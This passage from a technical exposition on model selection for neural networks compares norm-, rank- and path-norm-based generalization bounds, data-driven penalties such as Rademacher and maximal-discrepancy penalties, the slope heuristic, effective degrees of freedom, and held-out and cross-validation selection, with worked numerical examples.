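Another bound in the same book counts the weights and lets their size enter only through a logarithm. Under the same conditions on the activation, with V > 1, it is

$$16W\Big(L\ln V+2\ln(32W)+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(V-1)}\Big).$$

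The table compares these two bounds with the layer-by-layer bound on the pseudo-dimension, for V = 2, ε = 0.1, ten inputs and 20 units in each hidden layer. The activation is linear but cut off at −1 and 1, so all three bounds apply.

| Hidden layers | V^(L(L+1))/ε^(2L) | Norm bound with constants | Counting weights, with size in a logarithm | Pseudo-dimension bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 640,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 84,000 | 5,481 |
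| Two | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10²³ | 258,000 | 20,773 |
| Three | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10³³ | 451,000 | 44,344 |

Going from one hidden layer to three multiplies the norm bound by more than 10¹⁸ and the pseudo-dimension bound by 8. With W fixed, the pseudo-dimension bound grows only linearly in L. Bartlett's paper also has a version of the norm bound that does not restrict the first-layer weights, with a factor d and the smaller exponents 2(L − 1) and L(L − 1). Without constants and logarithms, this version gives 4,000, 6.4 million and 41 billion for one, two and three hidden layers, so it still grows far too fast with depth.

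The bound in which size appears inside a logarithm matters most for sigmoid and tanh units. Their pseudo-dimension bounds for these three architectures ranged from 27 million to 4.4 billion. Limiting the size of the weights and fixing a margin reduces these bounds to the values in the fourth column.

### Products of layer norms

*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) observes that most earlier norm bounds depend strongly on depth, often exponentially. Its own bound on the gap is of order √(L/n) times the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights), so the explicit dependence on depth is only √L. But the product itself can be large, as Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. If every weight matrix has rank r and all its nonzero singular values equal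 1, its squared Frobenius norm is r, and the number of examples needed is of order r^L.

Later bounds use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They combine the product of the layers' spectral norms with a sum of corrections, one for each layer. A layer's correction is small if its weights stay close to a reference matrix, such as the initial weights. PAC-Bayesian arguments, which start from the average risk of a network with randomly perturbed weights, also lead to bounds of this form, as *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes.

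Ledent and colleagues split each weight matrix into the directions it stretches strongly, whose parameters they count, and the rest, which they bound by its norm. The split can differ between layers, and one can tune it after training because the bound holds for all splits at once. If they count the parameters for every direction, a network with L layers, width w and weight matrices of rank r needs on the order of L²wr examples, compared with L²w² for ordinary weight counting.

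The following table gives these orders for width 100, leaving out constants and logarithms. All spectral norms are 1, and each matrix stretches r directions equally.

| Bound | Examples | r = 5, L = 4 | r = 5, L = 10 | r = 100, L = 4 | r = 100, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | r^L | 625 | 9.8 million | 10⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Product of spectral norms | L³wr | 32,000 | 500,000 | 640,000 | 10 million |
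| Rank | L²wr | 8,000 | 50,000 | 160,000 | 1 million |
| Weight counting | L²w² | 160,000 | 1 million | 160,000 | 1 million |

When the weight matrices have full rank, no norm bound in the table beats counting the weights. When they have low rank, norm bounds can do better, but only while the spectral norms stay near 1. Spectral norms of 2 would multiply the bounds in the first two rows by 4^L, which is 256 for four layers and about a million for ten. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes more use of rank. Its bound replaces each layer's width with an effective rank and has no explicit dependence on depth.

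### The path norm

The path norm is the sum, over all paths from the first layer to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. It is quick to compute, since one can replace all weights by their absolute values and sum layer by layer. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the path norm unchanged but generally changes the sum of squared weights. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) use path quantities to bound how much the output changes when the weights change, and their bound also covers networks with skip connections.

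For ReLU networks with one input and path norm Φ, the fat-shattering bound does not depend on depth. The slope of such a network is at most Φ, so its rises and falls on [−1, 1] add up to at most 2Φ, and the alternating-pattern argument again allows at most 1 + Φ/γ points. The bit-extraction networks that made the pseudo-dimension grow with depth can shatter many points only because their ramps need weights in the millions, which makes their path norms enormous. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) prove the stronger result that, with one input, extra depth enlarges the set of functions of a given norm by at most a fixed factor. It follows that with any number of inputs, deep networks of small norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any direction.

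For d inputs, they recover a bound on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class matches random signs on the sample:

$$2C\,\Phi\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(d+1)}{n}}.$$

Here C depends on the scale of the inputs and the first-layer weights. With ten inputs and the same Φ, the bound is only 57% larger for ten layers than for two.

However, holding Φ fixed is a strong assumption. Nakhleh and Nowak show that a network whose squared weights sum to R has a path norm of at most (R/L)^(L/2) if its first layer is suitably normalized. If R = 40, this bound is 20 for two layers, 100 for four and 1,024 for ten. The same amount of weight decay therefore controls the path norm much less tightly in a deep network.

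### Choosing between counting and norms

A penalty on the number of weights can be computed before training, but a norm penalty depends on the trained weights, so it can differ between two networks from the same class. Anthony and Bartlett note that neither kind of penalty is always better.

For squared loss with clipped predictions, the average gap between risk and training error is at most four times the Rademacher complexity. With a million examples and C = 1, the path-norm penalties for the three networks from the worked selection are 0.0156Φ, 0.0169Φ and 0.0182Φ for one, two and three hidden layers, where Φ is the path norm. Counting 32-bit weights gave penalties of 0.052, 0.086 and 0.109, so the path-norm penalty is smaller only if Φ is below about 3.3, 5.1 and 6.0, respectively.

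Networks rarely start with path norms that low. The usual Kaiming initialization draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/N, where N is the number of inputs to the unit. In a layer of width 20, the absolute weights into a unit then sum to about 5, so the initial path norms are about 5, 25 and 130, even without the first layer. Unless training reduces them considerably, counting the weights is better for these three networks.

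Width alone does not reverse this, because the break-even path norm and the initial path norm both grow like the square root of the width. With 2,000 units in one hidden layer, the counting penalty rises to 0.52 and the break-even path norm to 33, but the initial path norm rises to about 50. The norm penalty improves relative to the counting penalty when weight decay holds the path norm down as the network gets wider, or when one measures the weights differently. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses each unit's distance from its initial weights, for networks with one hidden layer. In its experiments, this version is much smaller than the standard path norm and hardly changes with width. How well any such norm predicts the error on new data has to be tested separately by experiment.

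*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting* (Yu, 2025) covers both regimes in one theorem. For regression with a path-norm penalty, the estimation error is at most on the order of the smaller of two rates. One is roughly 1/√n whatever the width, and the other is W log n / n, where W is the number of weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second rate is smaller up to about √n weights, or 1,000 weights for a million examples. The two rates require different penalty strengths, so one has to decide which regime a network is in before training it.

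For candidates that are already trained, one can compute both penalties and use the smaller for each network, as long as each guarantee gets half of the failure probability. The norm bound must also hold for all values of the norm at once, which one can ensure by rounding the measured norm up to the next value on a fixed grid and adding a search term. If the candidates are narrow and differ mainly in depth, the counting penalty usually determines which network is chosen. If they have many more weights than examples, the counting penalty exceeds 1 for all of them, and only a norm penalty can distinguish them.

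## Estimating the penalty from the data

A distribution-free penalty can be far larger than the actual distribution requires. *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities* (Lugosi and Nobel, 1999) gives the extreme case of inputs that take only q different values. Only a function's values at those q points matter, so every class is effectively q-dimensional, whatever its pseudo-dimension.

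Suppose a classification task has 50 equally likely input values and 10,000 examples. For the ReLU network with 20 hidden units, the pseudo-dimension gave a penalty of 1.09 at this sample size, which is useless. But no class can label 50 values in more than 2⁵⁰ ways, so someone who knew about the 50 values could apply Hoeffding's inequality to a list of 2⁵⁰ classifiers and use a penalty of about 0.04. Data-based penalties are meant to achieve a similar reduction without that knowledge.

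### Covers and labelings on the sample

Lugosi and Nobel split the sample in half and use the first half to build a cover of each class. Let Nₖ(r) be the covering number of class k at distance r, measured by the average difference in loss over the first half. A small radius r makes the list accurate but long. They balance the two by taking the smallest r, but at least 4/√n, that satisfies

$$r\ge\sqrt{\frac{16\ln N_k(r/2)}{n}}.$$

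With this radius r̂ₖ, the penalty is

$$C_k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_k(\hat r_k)+2\ln k}{n}}.$$

The rule then selects the function in each cover with the smallest error on the second half of the sample, and chooses among these functions by minimizing the sum of that error and the penalty. Each cover is fixed before the second half is used, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply directly. In the example with 50 values, the penalty is at most 0.059 without the search term.

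The guarantee has the form of the earlier oracle inequality. According to Lugosi and Nobel's 1998 preprint, the expected excess risk is at most

$$\min_k\Big[13.66\,\bar r_k+5.2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}+\inf_{f\in F_k}R(f)-R^*\Big],$$

where r̄ₖ is the balanced radius for the expected covering number under the true distribution. The bound can be finite, and even give a nearly optimal rate, when every class has infinite pseudo-dimension. Its constants are large, however. If we bound the covering number by 2⁵⁰ in the example, the first term is 3.2 at 10,000 examples and falls below 1 only after about 100,000.

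Computation is a more basic obstacle. Lugosi and Nobel note that their procedure is not feasible in general, because it requires the covering numbers and a smallest cover for each class.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi count labelings instead. Let Sₖ be the number of different labelings that class k produces on the n observed inputs, which can be far below the growth function. Their penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12\ln S_k+\ln 4}{n}}$$

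plus a search term. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality involves the expected number of labelings on 2n points, while Sₖ is the number on one sample of n points. Going from 2n points to n and from the expected number to its expected logarithm costs a factor of 3, and allowing for an unusually low count costs another factor of 4.

In the example, this gives a penalty of at most 0.20. On a distribution where the class produces nearly as many labelings as the growth function allows, the factor of 12 makes the penalty up to about 3.5 times as large as the distribution-free one. Counting the labelings that a class of networks produces is also hard. One could replace ln Sₖ by D ln(n + 1), where D is the size of the largest subset of the observed inputs that the class shatters, but D is no easier to compute.

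### Maximal discrepancy

The next method needs only a training algorithm. Write R̂⁽¹⁾(f) and R̂⁽²⁾(f) for the average losses of f on the first and second halves of the sample. The maximal discrepancy of a class is

$$\max_{f\in F_k}\big(\hat R^{(1)}(f)-\hat R^{(2)}(f)\big).$$

A class with a large discrepancy contains a function that does much better on one half of the sample than on the other. Both halves come from the same distribution, so such a class can fit chance patterns in the sample.

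For classification, one finds the maximum by flipping every label in the first half and retraining. A mistake on a flipped example is a correct answer on the original one, so the error of f on the modified sample is (1 − R̂⁽¹⁾(f) + R̂⁽²⁾(f))/2. Minimizing this error maximizes the discrepancy, and

$$\text{maximal discrepancy}=1-2\times(\text{lowest error after flipping}).$$

Take eight examples with one input, numbered here by the value of x:

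| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the sample | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After flipping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The candidates are the constant classifiers, networks with one hidden ReLU unit and networks with two. With one hidden unit, the predicted label can change at most once as x increases, and with two it can change at most twice.

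| Class | Training error | Lowest error after flipping | Discrepancy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 | 0.500 |
| One hidden unit | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Two hidden units | 0 | 2/8 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The rule selects one hidden unit, although two would fit every label. One can check the middle row with the classifier that predicts 1 at x = 1 and 0 elsewhere. It gets three of four labels wrong on the first half and two of four on the second, a difference of 0.25 in error rate.

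The proof again uses an imaginary second sample. On average, the largest difference in loss between two samples of n examples is no larger than between two samples of n/2 examples, such as the two halves of the training set. The expected discrepancy is therefore at least the expected largest gap between risk and training error. The discrepancy also varies from sample to sample, by order 1/√n, so the guarantee includes an allowance for this variation. With eight examples the allowance exceeds 1, so the toy sample only illustrates the arithmetic.

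### Random signs

The split into first and second halves is arbitrary, and a different one can give a quite different discrepancy when n is small. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi therefore also propose an average over random flips. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and write ℓ for the loss. The penalty is twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses,

$$M_k=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F_k}\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)\Big],$$

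where the expectation is over the signs only, with the data held fixed.

For classification, this equals 1 minus twice the average lowest error on the sample after flipping each label with probability 1/2. The flips turn any labels into fair coin tosses, so Mₖ depends on the inputs but not on the original labels. If a network's lowest error on these random labels averages 45%, its penalty is 0.10, and if it can fit any labels, its penalty is 1. One set of flips gives an estimate whose standard deviation is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Averaging ten sets reduces this to about 0.003, but each set requires training every candidate again.

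In the toy example, averaging over all 256 ways of flipping the labels gives penalties of 0.27, 0.58 and 0.74. The sums are 0.77, 0.70 and 0.74, so the rule again selects one hidden unit, though by a smaller margin.

In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii draws the signs once and takes the absolute value of the sum. He describes dimension-based penalties as conservative upper bounds on the resulting penalty.

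A short calculation shows how the two kinds of penalty are related. For a fixed labeling, the random sum in Mₖ is an average of n random signs plus a term common to all labelings, which has mean zero. The largest of S such averages has a mean of at most √(2 ln S/n), so

$$M_k\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln S_k}{n}}.$$

The random-sign penalty is thus at most about √2 times the growth-function penalty, and it can be much smaller. When the inputs take only 50 distinct values and there are 10,000 examples, both it and the expected maximal discrepancy are at most about 0.056. If the labels are coin tosses and the class produces every labeling of the 50 values, the expected largest amount by which risk exceeds training error is 0.028, half the penalty.

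Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi prove an oracle inequality for each of their penalties. The next table compares these inequalities with the one from the VC-dimension V. The last column uses the corrected final term of their Theorem 1, so its constants are slightly larger than the printed ones.

| Penalty | Complexity of class k in the bound | Search term | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension | √((V ln(2n) + ln 4)/n) | 1.41 √(ln k/n) | 1.3/√n |
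| Labelings on the sample | √((12 𝔼 ln Sₖ + ln 4)/n) | 8.95 √(ln k/n) | 9.8/√n |
| Maximal discrepancy | expected discrepancy | 4.59 √(ln k/n) | 5.4/√n |
| Random signs | 𝔼 Mₖ | 3 √(ln k/n) | 3.3/√n |

With a million examples, the last column is below 0.01 in every row, which is small compared with the penalties of 0.19 to 0.45 from the worked selection. Estimating the penalty therefore risks little, and the possible gain depends on the distribution.

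Koltchinskii's inequality shows that, with high probability, the risk of the selected function is at most the minimum over all classes of the lowest risk in the class plus five times the expected largest gap under the true distribution, up to terms of order 1/√n. When the classes have finite VC-dimension, this bound has the best possible worst-case rate up to a constant, without the log n factor in the distribution-free version.

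The label-flipping trick does not work for regression. The earlier bound of four times the Rademacher complexity of the outputs still applies to squared loss, but computing it requires maximizing the average of σᵢf(Xᵢ), which is a separate training problem with a different objective.

### The slope heuristic

One can keep the shape of the theoretical penalty and fit only its size to the data. For squared loss, the bounds for ReLU networks suggest a penalty of a · WL log W/n, where only the multiplier a is unknown. Birgé and Massart proposed a way to choose such multipliers in 2001, and *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (Arlot, 2019) surveys this method.

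The gap between the risk and the training error of f̂ₖ is mainly the sum of p₁, how much its risk exceeds that of the best function in the class, and p₂, how much its training error falls below that of the best function. In least-squares regression with D coefficients and noise variance σ², both average σ²D/n. If the penalty is smaller than p₂, fitting noise with larger models lowers the training error faster than the penalty rises, and the rule picks one of the largest. So p₂ is the minimal penalty. The right penalty is p₁ + p₂, or about 2p₂. *Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) gives this as the reason for doubling the minimal penalty.

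There are two ways to estimate the minimal penalty from the training errors. Once the models are large enough that the approximation error has stopped falling, the training error decreases linearly with the penalty shape, and the steepness of that line is the minimal multiplier. Alternatively, one can raise the multiplier a from zero and find the value at which the selected model suddenly changes from a very large one to a much smaller one. Either way, the final penalty uses twice the minimal multiplier.

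The following training errors are invented. The networks are fully connected, with 10 inputs and 20 units per hidden layer, and there are a million examples.

| Hidden layers | WL ln W/n | Training error (invented) | Penalty with a = 0.2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.2000 | 0.0005 | 0.2005 |
| 2 | 0.0129 | 0.1200 | 0.0026 | 0.1226 |
| 3 | 0.0302 | 0.1000 | 0.0060 | 0.1060 |
| 4 | 0.0549 | 0.0975 | 0.0110 | 0.1085 |
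| 5 | 0.0871 | 0.0943 | 0.0174 | 0.1117 |
| 6 | 0.1271 | 0.0903 | 0.0254 | 0.1157 |

From three hidden layers on, the training error falls by 0.1 per unit of the shape. A multiplier just below 0.1 selects six hidden layers, and one just above it selects three. The rule doubles 0.1 to 0.2, which also selects three. Plotting the errors against the shape also tests whether the shape is right. Each extra layer here adds 420 weights, but the drops in training error grow from 0.0025 to 0.0040, so a penalty proportional to W alone would not give a straight line.

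For least squares with linear models, part of this has been proved. Arlot assumes that the noise is normal and that the number of models grows at most like a power of n. With high probability, the selected dimension is at least 9n/10 when the multiplier is clearly below σ² and at most n/10 when it is clearly above. At twice σ², the risk of the selected model is within a factor close to 1 of the lowest among the models. The explicit constants require at least about 71,500 observations, and even then "clearly below" means below about half of σ².

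The theorem justifies looking for the jump but not fitting a line, which would need much tighter control of the approximation errors. In *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection*, Massart and Rivoirard prove that the jump also occurs at the same critical value when the noise consists of random signs.

None of these theorems covers neural networks. The functions a network can compute do not form a vector space, and nothing guarantees that p₁ and p₂ are equal or follow the shape of a worst-case bound. For classification with the 0–1 loss, Arlot knew of no theoretical result even for simpler models. The factor of two fails even for linear estimators such as ridge regression, which need a modified method, so it may also fail for networks trained with weight decay.

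Beyond the theorems, the evidence is experimental. Arlot lists successful uses in clustering, change-point detection and genomics. In a setting closer to neural networks, *Learning with tree tensor networks* (2020) applies the doubled jump to functions built from a tree of small arrays of numbers, with a penalty shape taken from theory. *Choosing the penalty in nonparametric regression* (2026) uses the heuristic for regression with dependent noise, but first in an idealized setting where the shape is known exactly.

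In practice the jump can break up into several small ones, and the line may not be straight. Arlot recommends computing the multiplier in five ways and accepting a model if at least three agree on it. If they all disagree, another method such as cross-validation is a good option. Slight overpenalization can also help. In one of Arlot's simulations, the best selection came from a penalty 12% above the theoretical optimum.

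### Effective degrees of freedom

For least squares with D coefficients, the right penalty was 2σ²D/n. A network has no obvious D, but one can define a replacement from how strongly the fitted values respond to the targets. If μᵢ is the mean of the i-th target and ŷᵢ its fitted value, the generalized degrees of freedom, which Ye introduced in 1998, are

$$\mathrm{GDF}=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E\,\hat y_i}{\partial\mu_i}.$$

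The GDF is 1 for a constant fitted to the average, D for a linear model with D coefficients, and n for a procedure that reproduces every target.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapt this to yes/no targets and networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. They flip a few targets at a time, retraining the network after each batch, until they have flipped every target once. After 100 passes, they regress each fitted value on its own target and add up the slopes. With 200 examples and 20 flips at a time, this takes 1,000 retrainings per network.

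In their first simulations the targets are independent of the inputs, so there is nothing to learn. The table shows their results for 200 examples and ten hidden units at three strengths of weight decay.

| Inputs | Weights | GDF, decay 0.01 | Decay 0.05 | Decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 binary | 61 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
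| 8 continuous | 101 | 178.4 | 143.3 | 116.4 |

The first two rows are instances of Lugosi and Nobel's example. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations of values, and four inputs have only sixteen. The GDF stays below these numbers, although the networks have 41 and 61 weights. In the last row, the GDF is larger than the number of weights, so a penalty of 2σ²W/n would be too small. Weight decay lowers the GDF in every row but does not change W or any bound based on W.

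Zhou and Landsittel compare the GDF with another estimate of the effective number of parameters, the drop in log-likelihood from the training data to held-out folds. The two estimates are close for simple networks. But for eight continuous inputs and the weakest decay, the GDF is 178 (standard error 1), while the estimate from the log-likelihood is 404 (standard error 57).

They also analyze 189 births, with low birth weight as the target. With ten hidden units and decay 0.01, cross-validation selects a network with two inputs, the mother's weight and any history of premature labor. Its GDF is 9.3, compared with 124.6 for the network with all eight inputs. Adding the GDF to the negative log-likelihood on the training data gives half of Akaike's information criterion (AIC), with the GDF as the number of parameters. Computed from their figures, this sum is about 112 for the small network, 147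 for the large one and 118 for a constant, so among these three the penalty selects the same network as cross-validation. The study covers only networks with one hidden layer and at most ten hidden units, and it mainly examines how stable the measures are, not how well they select networks.

An older approach replaces retraining with derivatives. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, add to the training loss the penalty

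$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(GQ^{-1}\big),$$

where G is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient across examples and Q is the average matrix of second derivatives, both at the trained weights. If the network can represent the true distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, then G = Q and the penalty is W/n, which is AIC up to a constant factor. For squared loss with noise of variance σ², it becomes 2σ²W/n. A network with 241 weights and 10,000 examples has a W/n of 0.024.

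This penalty is so small because, for large n, it estimates the average gap near one optimum instead of bounding the largest gap over the whole class. It can be unreliable for comparing models that are not nested. The training loss also fluctuates by order 1/√n, which is more than the penalty itself, and Murata and colleagues point out that this fluctuation cancels only between nested models. The penalty also uses the inverse of Q, which may not exist. If the larger network has an unnecessary hidden unit, the unit's output weight can be zero, and then its incoming weights do not affect the loss and Q has no inverse. Weight decay can repair this, but Zhou and Landsittel note that the second derivatives still take a lot of computation and are numerically unstable for large networks.

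*Deep P-Spline* (2025) uses generalized cross-validation, a related score that adjusts the training error for the effective number of parameters, to choose a deep network's structure while tuning its penalties.

### When training misses the minimum

Computing maximal discrepancy and random-sign penalties requires finding the lowest possible error on the flipped labels. If the optimizer stops at an error of 0.45 when 0.40 was possible, the penalty is 0.10 instead of 0.20. Poor training therefore makes these penalties too small, and the resulting bound on the risk can fail. Penalties based on the pseudo-dimension avoid this problem because they do not depend on training.

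Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi note that their theorem still applies if the optimizer minimizes over a smaller subset of the class, since the subset takes the place of the class. But the subset has to be the same for the original and the flipped labels, and the functions that gradient descent can reach may depend on the labels. Koltchinskii acknowledges that often only an approximate solution of unknown accuracy is available, and offers the alternative of computing the penalty over a finite pool of functions that the search has produced.

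The slope heuristic is sensitive to poor training in large networks. If training had left the network with six hidden layers at an error of 0.095 instead of 0.0903, a line from three hidden layers to six would be about half as steep, and the multiplier about half as large. The generalized degrees of freedom avoid this problem because they describe the fitting procedure used, whether or not it reached a minimum. But the 1,000 retrainings they require are practical only for networks that train in seconds.

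## Testing penalties against held-out data

A penalty estimates how far a network's risk exceeds its training error. To measure the risk directly, we set aside m of the n examples, train every candidate on the rest, and select the network with the lowest error on the m examples.

### The guarantee

Suppose we train K networks without looking at the held-out examples. Each network's held-out error is an average of m independent losses, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K held-out errors are within

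$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the corresponding risks. The selected network's risk is then at most 2ε above the lowest risk among the K networks. The pseudo-dimension does not appear in this bound, and neither does the activation function or the quality of the training. If the list of candidates has no fixed length, the theorem of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi applies, and the rule adds √(ln k/m) to the held-out error of the k-th candidate.

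If we hold out 100,000 of a million examples to compare the three ReLU networks from the worked selection, ε is 0.005 at 95% confidence, so the selected network is within 0.01 of the best of the three. The penalties computed from the dimension were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.45. With 10,000 examples, the smallest of those penalties was 1.09, while holding out 1,000 examples gives an ε of 0.05. Adding candidates increases ε only slightly, to 0.007 for 1,000 networks and 100,000 held-out examples.

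### What held-out selection gives up

The guarantee compares networks trained on n − m examples, which are usually a little worse than networks trained on all n. If the excess risk falls like 1/√n, holding out a tenth of the data raises it by about 5%. If it falls like 1/n, the increase is 11%.

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) proves that held-out selection loses little beyond the effect of training on fewer examples. If a fraction γ of n examples is held out, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk after held-out selection is at most the risk that any other selection rule would achieve from (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). The other rule may be anything that does not select absurdly large classes. The proof is short. Given the same (1 − γ)n examples, the other rule has to pick one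 of the same trained functions, and held-out selection comes close to the best of them. The loss from withholding data can be large only if the other rule's risk drops suddenly between (1 − γ)n and n training examples.

Many practitioners retrain the selected architecture on all n examples. This usually helps, but the guarantee covers only the network they tested.

Selection also makes the held-out data unsuitable as a test set, because the lowest of K held-out errors tends to be too low. Adding ε corrects for this, but an unbiased estimate needs fresh examples. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues see it as an advantage of penalties that they do not use the test set.

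The correction is larger if we design new candidates after seeing how earlier ones did. Suppose we try 100 networks in turn, and learn each time only whether the new one beat the best so far. We could have tested any of up to 2¹⁰⁰ networks, and the union bound has to include them all. With 100,000 held-out examples, ε is 0.019, compared with 0.006 for a fixed list of 100 networks.

### Bounds for cross-validation

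In k-fold cross-validation, we divide the sample into k parts, hold out each part in turn, and average the k held-out errors. This uses every example for both training and testing. Kearns and colleagues could not extend their theorem to this method, because the test sets are not independent of the training in other rounds.

Marcondes and Peixoto (2023), in *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds and The Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning*, prove bounds for both a single held-out sample and k-fold cross-validation. Call a class optimal if it contains a function with the lowest risk available in any class, and let Δ be the gap between this risk and the lowest risk in the best class that is not optimal. For bounded losses, the probability of selecting a class that is not optimal is at most

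$$k\,M\,\big[B_{\text{train}}(\Delta/8)+B_{\text{test}}(\Delta/4)\big].$$

Here B(ε) is the usual bound on the probability that risk and average loss differ by more than ε for some function in a class, for samples of the size used in training or testing. It depends on the largest VC-dimension among the listed classes. M is the number of classes that no other class contains, so it is 1 for a nested list of any length.

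The dimension reappears in this theorem because the rule has to identify a class that contains the best possible function. That is harder than held-out selection, which only has to find a network about as good as the best trained one. If Δ is 0.02 for the three networks of the worked selection, the training samples must be large enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.0025, which takes about 108 billion examples by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality. A small Δ makes the bound worse, even though choosing the wrong class then does little harm.

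An earlier version of the paper, *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation*, says that such pessimistic bounds may not be useful in practice. The bound does show why building the list of classes from knowledge of the problem can help, since this can reduce both M and the largest dimension.

### Learning intervals

Kearns and colleagues compared held-out selection with two penalties on a task where they could compute every risk exactly. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The target divides this range into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, and noise flips each label with probability η. Class d contains all functions whose label changes at most d times. A network with one input, d hidden threshold units and a threshold output computes the same functions, so selecting a class means choosing the number of hidden units. Unlike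 ordinary training, their algorithm always finds the lowest training error in each class.

They compared three rules:

- Guaranteed risk minimization (GRM), adapted from Vapnik, minimizes R̂ + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + R̂n/d)).
- Minimum description length (MDL) minimizes H(R̂) + H(d/n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is roughly the number of bits per example needed to record where the function changes its label and which examples it gets wrong.
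- Held-out selection trains on 90% of the examples and tests on the other 10%.

Vapnik's original formula has d(ln(2n/d) + 1) in place of d. Kearns and colleagues dropped the logarithm because it made the rule uncompetitive. For example, if the training error is 0.5 for a constant function and 0.2 for one with 100 label changes, the original formula selects the constant until there are about 5,000 examples, while the modified formula does so only until there are about 890.

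With 20% noise, they averaged ten runs at each sample size:

| Examples | GRM | MDL | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 | Too few label changes, highest error | Fits every label, lowest error | In between |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | Reaches 100 changes at about 1,500, lowest error | Still fits every label, error stuck near 0.2 | In between |
| Above about 2,500 | About 100 changes | Drops to 100 changes, same error as GRM | Slightly higher error |

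MDL fits the noise even in fairly large samples because its score has two local minima. With 2,000 examples, fitting every label takes about 676 changes and scores 0.92, while the correct 100 changes score about 1.01. With 4,000 examples, the scores are 0.91 and 0.89, so MDL selects the correct number, which now has the lower score.

MDL underfits for much longer as the noise increases. Without noise, all three rules quickly settle on 100 changes. With 10% noise, MDL recovers shortly after 2,000 examples. With 40% noise, it has not recovered at 15,000, and it should switch at about 36,000 according to the same comparison of scores. As the noise increases, GRM underfits for only slightly longer, and held-out selection varies more from sample to sample.

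Adjusting the penalties did not help. Halving the GRM penalty lowered the error for small samples, but the rule then overfitted larger ones and needed more examples than MDL to return to 100 changes. Raising the MDL penalty by a quarter gives fitting every label a score above 1, the score of a constant, and the rule then selected no changes until there were nearly 2,000 examples. Held-out selection was never the best rule, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty at every sample size.

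### Two problems that no fixed formula can solve

Kearns and colleagues also prove a limit on rules that score class d by a fixed formula G(R̂, d/n), where G increases with both the training error R̂ and the complexity d/n. There are two problems such that every rule of this kind has a risk well above the best available on at least one of them. The example below is a numerical version of the argument.

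In the noise problem, the classes are the interval functions, the true label is always 0, and noise flips 40% of the labels. A constant function is the best choice, but the training error falls from 0.40 for a constant to zero for a function that changes label about 0.48n times.

In the parity problem, the inputs are long strings of bits, and there is no noise. A parity function indicates whether a particular set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Class d contains all parities of sets chosen from the first d bits, and the target is the parity of the first n/2 bits. Any other parity agrees with the target on only half the inputs. We make 40% of the examples one special input on which all the functions agree, so every class with d < n/2 has a risk of 0.30. At d = n/2 the risk is zero, since the 0.6n ordinary examples are enough to identify the target.

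Suppose a rule solves the parity problem by selecting d = n/2. Then G must be lower at n/2, where the training error is zero, than at every smaller d, where the training error is 0.30 at d = 0 and lower after that. In the noise problem, the training error is also zero at n/2, but for all d up to about 0.4n it is higher than in the parity problem. Since G increases with the training error, the rule rejects these small classes too and fits the noise.

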